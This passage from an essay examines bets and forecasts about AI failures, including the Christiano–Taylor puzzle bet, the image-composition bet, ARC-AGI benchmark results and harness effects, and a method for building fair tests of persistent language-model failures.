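| X | Y | A | B |
| X | Y | B | C |
| X | Y | C | A |

Christiano gave a 70% chance that a model would solve the puzzle by the end of 2024. He was willing to replace it with unpublished puzzles of similar difficulty, and Taylor had written seven. She predicted that the best model would probably not solve four of eight, including one already discussed. They agreed that a model had to get the answer without anyone pointing out its mistakes. Taylor said beforehand that if she lost, she might conclude that short-term progress was going about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought.

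Near the end of 2024 Taylor gave o1 eight puzzles about arranging coloured stones, and it solved seven. She wrote that Christiano had expected this and she had not. Anyone can check the grids by eye, and the seven are correct. A bar of four out of eight is low, since a model with a true success rate of 40% would clear it about 41% of the time. But such a model would have less than a 1% chance of solving seven or more, so luck isn't a plausible explanation.

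This is the cleanest settlement of the forecasts about language models, and it required almost no resources. Christiano and Taylor had a number, a date, held-out items and a rule about hints. But the forecast was narrow. In the same exchange, Christiano had made a broader one, giving a "wildly" guessed 50% chance that by the end of 2024 Taylor couldn't, with an hour of tinkering, design any such task that was easy for humans, meaning that at least 5% of college graduates could do it in five minutes. Testing that forecast would have required a new search for tasks, so o1's success on eight prepared puzzles doesn't settle it.

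### Five pictures for $100

The bet between Alexander and a reader called Vitor concerned image models. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly, such as by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the description put it on a fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. Vitor thought the problem came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it might require solving AI as a whole.

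They agreed on five prompts. One was for a picture in the style of stained glass of a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder. On 1 June 2025 they would generate ten images for each prompt with the best image model available, which Alexander would choose. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern would judge any disagreement. Because some models of the time refused to draw people, robots could stand in for them.

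Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted the cat in a top hat, the llama with a bell on its tail and the farmer with a red basketball as successes. His readers objected strongly enough that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the images. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the farmer didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

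Chen graded the same prompts again in January 2024, using DALL-E 3, and gave it two out of five. Prediction market traders had put a 62% chance on a win by the end of 2023, and some were furious. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* called that model's results "fairly convincing" but cautioned that a strict grader might not find the ball red enough. Alexander gave those pictures three out of five; the raven was not in stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. On the agreed date, GPT-4o got all five. Gwern ruled for Alexander and accepted the ball as red, given the picture's yellow tint.

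Waiting until the bet's full term ended produced a clear result, whereas earlier there had been a dispute about shades of orange. Having someone other than Alexander do the grading also mattered, because his own count in 2022 was two higher than the graders'.

The terms were more generous to the models than they look. If each image has a chance q of being right, at least one of ten is right with probability

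1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

A model that gets one image in ten right has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of doing so on three or more of five equally hard prompts. Getting one image in 15 right would be enough for an even chance of winning. The bet therefore tested whether a model could *sometimes* draw the scene. Alexander wrote afterwards that the graders had been right to reject earlier models because they were getting some pictures right by coincidence, but the terms of the bet allowed coincidences. GPT-4o produced its pictures on the first try, so it did not need the extra attempts.

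In September 2022, a reader of Marcus's newsletter thought the bet set a very low bar. Alexander's own test gave some support to Marcus's later view that winning the bet didn't mean image models had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model couldn't get every detail right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to recall a long description heard once, but admitted he couldn't prove it. Vitor had bet $100 on five scenes, but his view about world models was much broader.

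### Three obvious questions in 2028

The forecast closest to the 2023 request is a market that is still open, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* Alexander set it up on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. The market resolves to yes if Marcus, or someone else in his role, finds three "extremely obvious" questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. "Bizarre hacking-like tricks" don't count.

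The market's probability was 43% in October 2025. By 10 June 2026 it was 40%, with 385 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. It hardly changed while models were improving quickly, perhaps because much of the uncertainty is about the question's wording.

The exclusion of tricks caused the most trouble. Alexander's example of a trick is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that had its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary but seems to have been so rare in the training text that the model reacted to it erratically. One trader pointed out that asking for the last letter of a very similar word is a plain question to a human. Another thought it reasonable to exclude all errors caused by tokens, which might also exclude questions about the letters in "strawberry". Alexander did not clarify the exclusion, and a trader opened a duplicate market without it.

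Traders also disagreed about tools. One argued that running code prevents letter-counting errors and similar slips. Another replied that a chatbot may not run code unless the user tells it to, and that such mistakes should count. The term "leading chatbot" doesn't specify whether mistakes made without code count, or whether the tester may choose a fast mode with little reasoning.

Traders also discussed how the average teenager would do on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus had said that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve it with eight discs. Solving it with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight. One trader did it without a mistake but found it tedious, and doubted that the average teenager would sit through it, even if most could solve it. Another argued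 that anyone who can do eight discs can do 12, since the method is the same. But more moves give a person who knows the method more chances to slip. Someone who gets 99.9% of moves right will finish eight discs without a mistake 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time, and 12 discs, which take 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time.

The car wash question shows how much the word "certainly" could matter. GPT-5.2 failed it every time, which meets the condition about failing half the time. But more than a quarter of the people polled also chose to walk, so a trader who bet on no could argue that it isn't a question an average teenager could "certainly" answer.

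High average scores don't decide the matter either. One trader cited Claude Opus 4's 58% on SimpleBench, and the best models have since passed the test's human baseline, which comes from a small sample. But a model that scores 86.6% on 213 questions still fails the equivalent of about 28 of them, and the market requires only three failures.

#### How many runs "half the time" takes

Suppose that a chatbot's true failure rate on some question is either 40%, which shouldn't count, or 60%, which should. In n runs the observed share of failures has a standard deviation of √(0.24/n). To keep the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% in both cases, the distance of 0.1 from the halfway mark has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

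n ≈ 0.24 × (1.645 / 0.1)² ≈ 65

The exact calculation gives 67 runs. Reducing the chance of error to 1% takes about 130 runs. With ten runs, a question with a 40% failure rate would produce five or more failures 37% of the time.

This matters more because a critic will try many questions and submit the worst. If someone runs ten questions ten times each, and each has a true failure rate of 40%, there is a 77% chance that at least three will appear to qualify. The market would then resolve to yes even though none of them should count. With 67 runs each, the chance falls to about 1%. Rerunning only the chosen questions would also help, because most of those that qualified by luck would not qualify again. The market's terms don't specify a number of runs.

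#### Who decides

One trader was "about 99%" sure that markets like this would resolve according to how people felt at the time. Other markets have used stricter criteria, with mixed success. *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, which covers the end of 2026, rules out code, web access and other outside tools, and counts only models available to at least tens of thousands of people. It resolves to yes if there is one known task that most humans can solve and no model can. It resolves to no only if it is clear that a single model can solve *any* task that most humans can, which no finite amount of testing could show.

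*By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* is a market on another of Marcus's predictions. Its creator set the deadline at the end of 2029, because Marcus hadn't said whether he meant the start or the end of the year, and chose to judge the outcome personally rather than leave it to Marcus. Traders gave a 96% chance that AI would manage it. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, in a copy saved in March 2026, shows a 50% chance that pure language models will still make "stupid errors", though that market had only 16 traders. Traders came closer to a consensus on the definite task, even though it was loosely worded, than on "stupid errors".

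## Tests that search for new failures in Go programs and ARC-AGI

The 2028 market calls for a new search for failures rather than a repeat of the old questions, so a model could answer every old question correctly and still fail. This has happened with programs that play Go and with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The makers of ARC-AGI write a new version as models get better at the last one.

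### A weak player that beats KataGo

The attacks on KataGo that came up around the 2023 request began as an automated search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, which makes them good at Go in general. The adversary instead played against KataGo and was rewarded for winning, so it learned which positions lead KataGo to blunder.

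The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. Roughly, it gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the threat until it is too late. The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it. Pelrine, who beat a Go program 14 games to one, was one of the researchers.

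KataGo's developers have trained it on games of this kind. A post cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) is titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now", where cyclic groups are the rings. But Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions trained to resist their attack. A ring can take a huge number of shapes, and a program that has learned to defend some of them may still misjudge others. Replaying the old games would test only the shapes that the program has trained on, while an opponent that keeps learning can look for shapes that the program still misjudges.

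Finding a failure in KataGo was also much harder than repeating it. Training the adversary took nearly 14% as much computing as training KataGo itself, but the trained adversary then won about 97% of its games against KataGo. Counting each win as a new failure would make KataGo seem to fail constantly, although the wins mostly exploit a single weakness.

### What carries over to language models

The Go result shows that a program that plays very well on average can still make gross mistakes, and that training it on a known mistake may fix only some mistakes of that kind. Both points plausibly apply to language models.

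The cause of the weakness applies less readily to language models. KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, and it probably encountered few dangerous rings because neither side was trying to build them. Language models learn from text written by people, so their gaps should be different. The attack therefore isn't direct evidence that language models have a similar weakness, let alone that deep learning can't reach general intelligence.

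Searching for failures is also much easier in Go. The adversary could play an enormous number of games against a fixed opponent, and the rules determined the winner. A critic of a language model has to write each question, confirm that people find it easy and mark the answers. Automated question writers like those described earlier come closest to searching the way the adversary did.

### Coloured grids that people can solve

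The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same change, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARC de Triumph*, Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

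| Version | Launch | People | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | About 85% | 20% (2020 contest) | Over 90% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) |
| 2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 0% for plain language models, single digits for reasoning models | Over 90% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) |
| 3 | March 2026 | People solved all 135 games | Below 1% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

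According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers enlarged language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on version 1's puzzles stayed around 34%. Chollet told Sherwood News that OpenAI's GPT models had all scored near zero. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored only 10%.

A critic answering the 2023 request could therefore have offered version 1 and won the bet on GPT-4.5, but would have lost it on o3, a reasoning model. In December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 came out, o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power at an estimated $3,400 per puzzle.

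Version 2 kept the format but used puzzles that were harder for reasoning models. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported at the launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. A puzzle that two people solved and eight failed would meet this standard, which is looser than "easy for people" suggests. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6%.

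A year later, four teams in the foundation's annual contest passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says that Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 replaced the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the format. The player receives a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and get through a series of levels.

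People given no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the leading models tested, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.25%, and Grok-4.20 scored zero.

GPT-5.6 shows the sharpest contrast between scores on old and new items. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that in July 2026 the model scored above 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on version 3. On version 1, GPT-5.6 could have failed at most about a ninth of the items that GPT-4.5 failed, so retesting it on only those items would have made the problem look almost solved. The low score on version 3 puzzled OpenAI, whose *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding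 open problem in mathematics.

#### What a score means

The percentages aren't comparable across versions. In version 3, a model loses marks for wasted moves as well as for levels it can't finish. Its score on each completed level is

(baseline player's actions / model's actions)²

The baseline player is the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A model that takes ten times as many actions as this person scores 1% on the level, not 10%. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, but the total can't exceed 100%.

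A middling score is therefore ambiguous. A model gets 50% if it finishes half the levels as efficiently as the baseline player and fails the rest, or if it finishes every level with 41% more actions than that player. Scores below 1% are easier to interpret. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times as many actions as people needed, so any level it finished would score at least 4%. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37% means that it finished levels worth at most about 9% of the total weight, so its low score came mostly from failing levels rather than finishing them slowly.

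The formula also makes 100% a demanding standard for people. A person who took 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline player would score 44%. People can solve all the games, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

### From below 1% to near-perfect scores

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's May 2026 analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such facts to work out how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 found out how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container first. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks.

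These look like the failures Marcus attributes to the lack of a world model. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome them, at least in these games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking each game. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Its score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. A provider adapter instead preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

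| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, so keeping its earlier work mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

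OpenAI had already reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 with similar settings. This is probably a score on the public games, while the official 7.8% comes from held-out ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold, and according to OpenAI's title, the scores tripled. A tripling fits much better with the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues give for the model on the public games.

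Chollet responded by allowing general settings that any customer can use and ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark. This seems right. A person playing these games remembers their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards most of the model's reasoning partly tests how well the model takes notes. The adapter scores are better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness is more useful for comparing developers, because every model gets the same interface.

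Researchers working with Duke University found that Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand for particular games, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but zero on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues built a more general harness, in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program and checks them against what happens. With it, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 with the second model and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat.

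### When nobody can write another easy task

Chollet has proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Passing any particular set of tasks doesn't meet this criterion, because someone may still find more such tasks in a new search.

ARC Prize has applied this fairly consistently. In April 2026, Chollet said that a rapid rise in version 3 scores would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When the rise came, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it meaningful progress but not general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his reminder that the foundation said at the launch that top scores wouldn't be proof of general intelligence. This consistency avoids the usual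 quarrel about critics who change their standard after a model meets it.

However, the criterion shares a weakness with the market on simple text-based tasks, because no number of unsuccessful searches can show that it has been met. It also gives every gap the same importance, so an AI that did nearly all human work but couldn't count steaming coffee mugs would still not meet it.

A model might also reach the right grid through a shortcut, without using the idea that the puzzle was meant to test. To check for this, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the rules that models and people use to solve similar grid puzzles. New puzzles can expose a shortcut that stops working on them, but Chollet's criterion wouldn't detect one that keeps working.

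Each new version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. AI took five years to match people on version 1, about 16 months to pass 90% on version 2, and just over five months to reach 99.9% on version 3 with the adapter. ARC Prize spent longer building version 3, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes six months of work before the final stretch. Part of the speed-up may come from developers paying more attention to a famous benchmark. Simple failures haven't necessarily become rare, since most models in February 2026 failed the car wash question, which is only a sentence or two long.

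Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch version 4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It may be difficult to keep such tasks easy for ordinary people. If people fail them too, a model's failure won't count under Chollet's criterion.

### Counting attempts per failure

Retesting a new model on its predecessor's failures measures the share it has overcome. Searching for new failures can measure how hard the next one is to find, but only if the tester counts unsuccessful attempts. ANLI reports that its writers needed about five attempts per confirmed mistake against BERT and about 12 against RoBERTa. Most critics don't count their unsuccessful attempts, and ARC Prize's scores don't show how many game ideas its designers had to discard.

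The two measures can give very different pictures. Suppose that an older model fails a share f of a tester's questions. Its successor still fails a share s of those, and also fails a share b of the questions that the older model passed. The successor's overall failure rate is

f′ = s·f + b·(1 − f)

and the tester needs an average of 1/f′ attempts to find a failure. In the following invented example, the older model fails 20% of questions, so each failure takes five attempts to find. All three successors pass 90% of the older model's published failures.

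| What changed in the successor | Failure rate on new questions | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|
| It improved generally (s = 10%, b = 0) | 2% | 50 |
| It improved but also slid back (s = 10%, b = 5%) | 6% | 17 |
| Its developer mostly fixed the published items (s = 60% on new questions, b = 0) | 12% | 8 |

Unlike a replay of old failures, a search for new ones can distinguish these successors, provided the same people search both models with the same tools, ideally without knowing which is which.

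Testers should count every question they tried, including each rewording as a separate attempt. They should count a failure only if reruns confirm it and people find the question easy. Variants of the same mistake should count once, or a tester could find one weakness like KataGo's and report hundreds of failures. For automated searches, the amount of computation matters too, since a program can make a million attempts with little computation.

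A small number of failures gives only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If Marcus had needed 60 independent attempts to find his six failures in GPT-4o's images, the estimate would be ten attempts per failure, but the 95% range would run from about five to 27. He would have needed a much longer search, or a very large change between models, to show that the next model was better.

A search that finds no failures is also informative. After n independent attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound like this could replace "nobody can" in Chollet's criterion. If skilled people made 3,000 serious attempts to write a task that is easy for people and hard for a model, and none succeeded, the success rate of such attempts would probably be below about one in 1,000.

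## How to build such a test, and what a pass or a failure shows

A critic who wanted to meet the 2023 request today would need one class of problem, a few hundred short questions, and rules that both sides accept before the next model exists. None of this is expensive, but it is hard to choose a class that the current model fails, that people find easy, and that the next model will probably fail too.

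### A class with a reason to last

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* offers a good candidate. It includes 97 "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles edited to make their answers obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must say whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, though proving it takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving all the chameleons maroon.

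GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals but only 20% of the unpuzzles, while o3 solved 88% and 74%. The class of failure to test is therefore giving the memorised solution to a famous puzzle when the question asked has a different and easier answer. The critic should write this definition down so that nobody can later count a different kind of error, such as miscounting letters, as an example of this failure.

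The reason to expect this failure to last is that the web is full of the famous puzzles and their solutions, and developers train each new model on that text. McCoy and colleagues gave the same reason for their cipher results. But a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice how a puzzle has been changed.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares real riddles with similar questions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the plain questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.6% of the plain questions right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in 3.4% of its answers to plain questions, down from 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Informed people could disagree about what the next model will do, which makes this class worth testing.

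### Writing the items

Each item needs three forms. Here is an invented example:

| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of eight identical-looking coins is a heavier fake. How many weighings on a balance are enough to find it? | Two |
| Altered | One of eight coins is a heavier fake, and it is the only red one. How many weighings on a balance does it take to find it? | None |
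| Shifted | One of eight lockers holds a wet towel, and it is the only one with a green door. How many lockers must you open to know which one it is? | None |

The altered form of the famous puzzle is the test itself. The shifted form keeps the easy logic but removes the resemblance to the famous puzzle, so it shows whether the resemblance causes the mistake. The original puzzle is included to detect models that have learned to assume every famous puzzle has been made trivial.

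The shifted form comes from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, which includes shifted versions of 64 unpuzzles. GPT-4o solved 33% of those unpuzzles and 52% of the shifted versions, while o3 solved 75% and 80%. The gap for o3 is only three questions, which could easily be chance. But o3 failed 13 shifted questions that the researchers intended to be obvious. Either o3 was still poor at some very easy logic, or some of the questions were harder than intended.

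The critic should base each item on a different puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, about six per puzzle. A model that fails one version probably tends to fail the others. If the correlation between versions of the same puzzle were 0.3 (an invented figure), the 149 items would carry about as much information as 60 independent ones (149 / (1 + 5 × 0.3)).

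### Testing people before models

People should answer the altered and shifted items before anyone runs a model on them. This guards against wrong answer keys and against what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

People and models have to be tested under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. For the puzzle test, people and models should get the same one-paragraph instruction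 and the same two practice items. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also points out that people get tired, so each person should answer perhaps 20 items rather than 200.

The critic then drops any item that fewer than nine people in ten get right. Because regression to the mean affects people's scores too, the first group's score on the remaining items will be slightly too high, so a second group should supply the human baseline.

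### Measuring the old model and sealing the rest

The critic will have tried a few dozen items on the current model to check that it has trouble with the class. Those items should be left out of the test. The critic then draws 80 of the remaining items at random, runs the model five times on each, and takes the majority result. All 80 stay in the test, including those the model passes. The first condition, that the model look dumb, could mean that it fails at least half the altered items while people pass at least 90%.

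A critic should record the model's dated version, because the name "GPT-4" alone won't show later which version failed. In 2023, some readers of the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* thought that GPT-4 was getting better at counting words and letters from one week to the next.

Those 80 items have now passed through the developer's servers, so the critic draws another 80 that no model has seen, publishes a hash of them and leaves a copy with someone both sides trust. When the successor comes out, that person runs both models on the sealed items. If the developer has withdrawn the old model by then, its score on the first 80 is a usable but less precise substitute.

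The two sides also agree in advance on how to judge the results. The failure has persisted if the successor still fails more than half of the altered items that the old model fails. The successor has overcome it if it passes at least 72 of the 80 altered items and does no worse on the originals. Anything in between is partial progress, and neither side wins.

The test should limit prompting, because prompts can change scores. Each side could write one prompt using the discarded items, and each model would keep the higher of its two scores. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models to read each problem twice and not to use memorised solutions, among other rules, scores rose by five to ten percentage points, but most of the failures remained. InternLM, for instance, went from 27% to 37%. The test should also specify the reasoning setting and a token limit high enough that no model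 runs out.

### Comparing the two models

Suppose the results on the 80 altered items are as follows:

| | Successor passes | Successor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 18 | 12 |
| **Old model fails** | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 |

The old model passed 30 of the 80 items and the successor passed 38, so the score rose by ten percentage points. Replaying only the old model's 50 failures would have shown that 20 were fixed, but it would have missed the 12 items that the old model had passed and the successor failed.

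As with the two versions of GPT-3, the items on which the result changed should split about evenly if neither model is better. McNemar's test measures how far these 32 items are from an even split. With b items newly passed and c newly failed,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 12)² / 32 = 2.0

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time (22% by an exact calculation), so the gain is neither established nor ruled out. The 95% range for the change runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 24. With twice as many items and the same proportions, χ² would be 4.0 and the probability just under 5%.

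Real results show how much a replay can hide. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published paired results on their 149 altered puzzles for three pairs of models:

| Pair | Newly passed | Newly failed | Old failures that persist | Change in score | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 48 | 3 | 57 of 105 (54%) | +30 points | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 33 | 18 | 44 of 77 (57%) | +10 points | 4.4 |
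| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 | 37 | 25 | 43 of 80 (54%) | +8 points | 2.3 |

Persistence is almost the same in all three pairs, and a critic who had bet that most failures would continue would have won all three bets narrowly. But o3 doubled GPT-4o's score and lost almost nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed more than a third of the items its predecessor had passed. The gain for Claude could be chance. The one for Gemini is doubtful too, because the items come in families and the test treats them as independent. (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are also a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, not a model and its successor.)

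Read literally, the 2023 request is only for the persistence column. That column shows whether failures last, which was Marcus's question, but not whether the models are getting better.

### What a pass should change

Take two hypotheses. Under the first, current methods can never handle the class. Under the second, further development will handle it. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if development will handle it) / P(pass if the method never can)

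Suppose a successor would pass a test on fresh items with probability 0.8 under the second hypothesis and 0.1 under the first, since luck or a flawed test could produce a pass even if the method can't do the task. A pass should then move someone who started at even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of development. If the items have leaked, a pass is likely under either hypothesis. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the odds would move only to 1.5 to 1.

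The probability of a failure on fresh items is 0.2 if the limit is not permanent and 0.9 if it is, so a failure turns even odds into 4.5 to 1 in favour of a permanent limit. On leaked items the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, which gives 4 to 1. In this example, contamination makes a pass much weaker evidence but hardly weakens a failure, because the model failed despite having had the chance to memorise the questions. Marcus could fairly keep using an old, public prompt as long as models get it wrong, but once they get it right, the optimist needs new prompts.

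The figure of 0.8 assumes that the improvement arrives with the next model. Someone who believes only that it will come eventually might give the next model a 40% chance. A pass on fresh items would then move even odds to 4 to 1 in favor of that view, but a failure would move them only to 1.5 to 1 against it. One model's failure is weak evidence against a prediction without a date, so it is worth asking optimists for dates as well as asking critics for prompts.

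The first hypothesis also needs a definition of "the method". In 2022, Marcus made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems (programs that follow explicit rules). A chatbot that writes and runs code arguably fits that description, so he could accept that it passed without giving up his claim. Both sides can avoid this argument in the puzzle test by switching tools off.

A claim that no language model can do something also fails as soon as one model does it. If Gemini 3.1 Pro still almost never makes the mistake of looking for tricks when tested on sealed items, and this isn't the result of a targeted fix, that would refute the claim for this class, however badly Claude or GPT models did. Their failures would then be evidence about how Anthropic and OpenAI trained them.

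### What a failure can come from

If the successor fails, the first thing to check is the test item. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered a puzzle about three ants on a triangle so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they can't collide, but models from all three leading developers answered that the probability of a collision was three-quarters. One explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable repair because the phrase makes little sense as written. In another item, a dog crosses a river in the rain without wetting its fur. The answer key says that the dog is bald, and the marking scheme rejects the answer that the river was frozen.

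The same problem affects questions that no model solves. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on the riddle "I'm gone before you know it, yet I go on and on", and all of them failed. The two best models answered "time", which differs from the reference answer but fits the riddle well enough that many people might give it too.

Other failures are clearly genuine. One model, when asked which of three rooms was safest, chose the one with lions that hadn't eaten for three days, on the grounds that they would be dead or too weak to attack. That reasoning fits the familiar version of the riddle, in which the lions haven't eaten for years.

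#### Performance and competence

Even when the items are sound, a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because something kept it from using an ability it has. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they do know and just have poor control of their hands.

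Removing the obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that could learn to tell whether two shapes touched but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Neither human eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain why the networks did worse than people, so he concluded that the difference was probably deep.

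Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and list three kinds of obstacle. First, the task may demand something irrelevant to the ability being tested. For example, a model that gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" may still do badly when asked which sentence is better. Second, the model may be unable to do enough computation before it answers. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another, as when a small network has learned a general method for addition but its memorised answers still disrupt it.

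The unpuzzles look like a case of interference, and the shifted items test that explanation. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52% without the famous wording, so the wording explains some of its failures, but not the nearly half of the shifted questions it still got wrong. A defender who blames a failure on performance should likewise predict that removing a particular obstacle will raise the score, because the excuse is worth little without such a prediction.

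#### Passes without the ability

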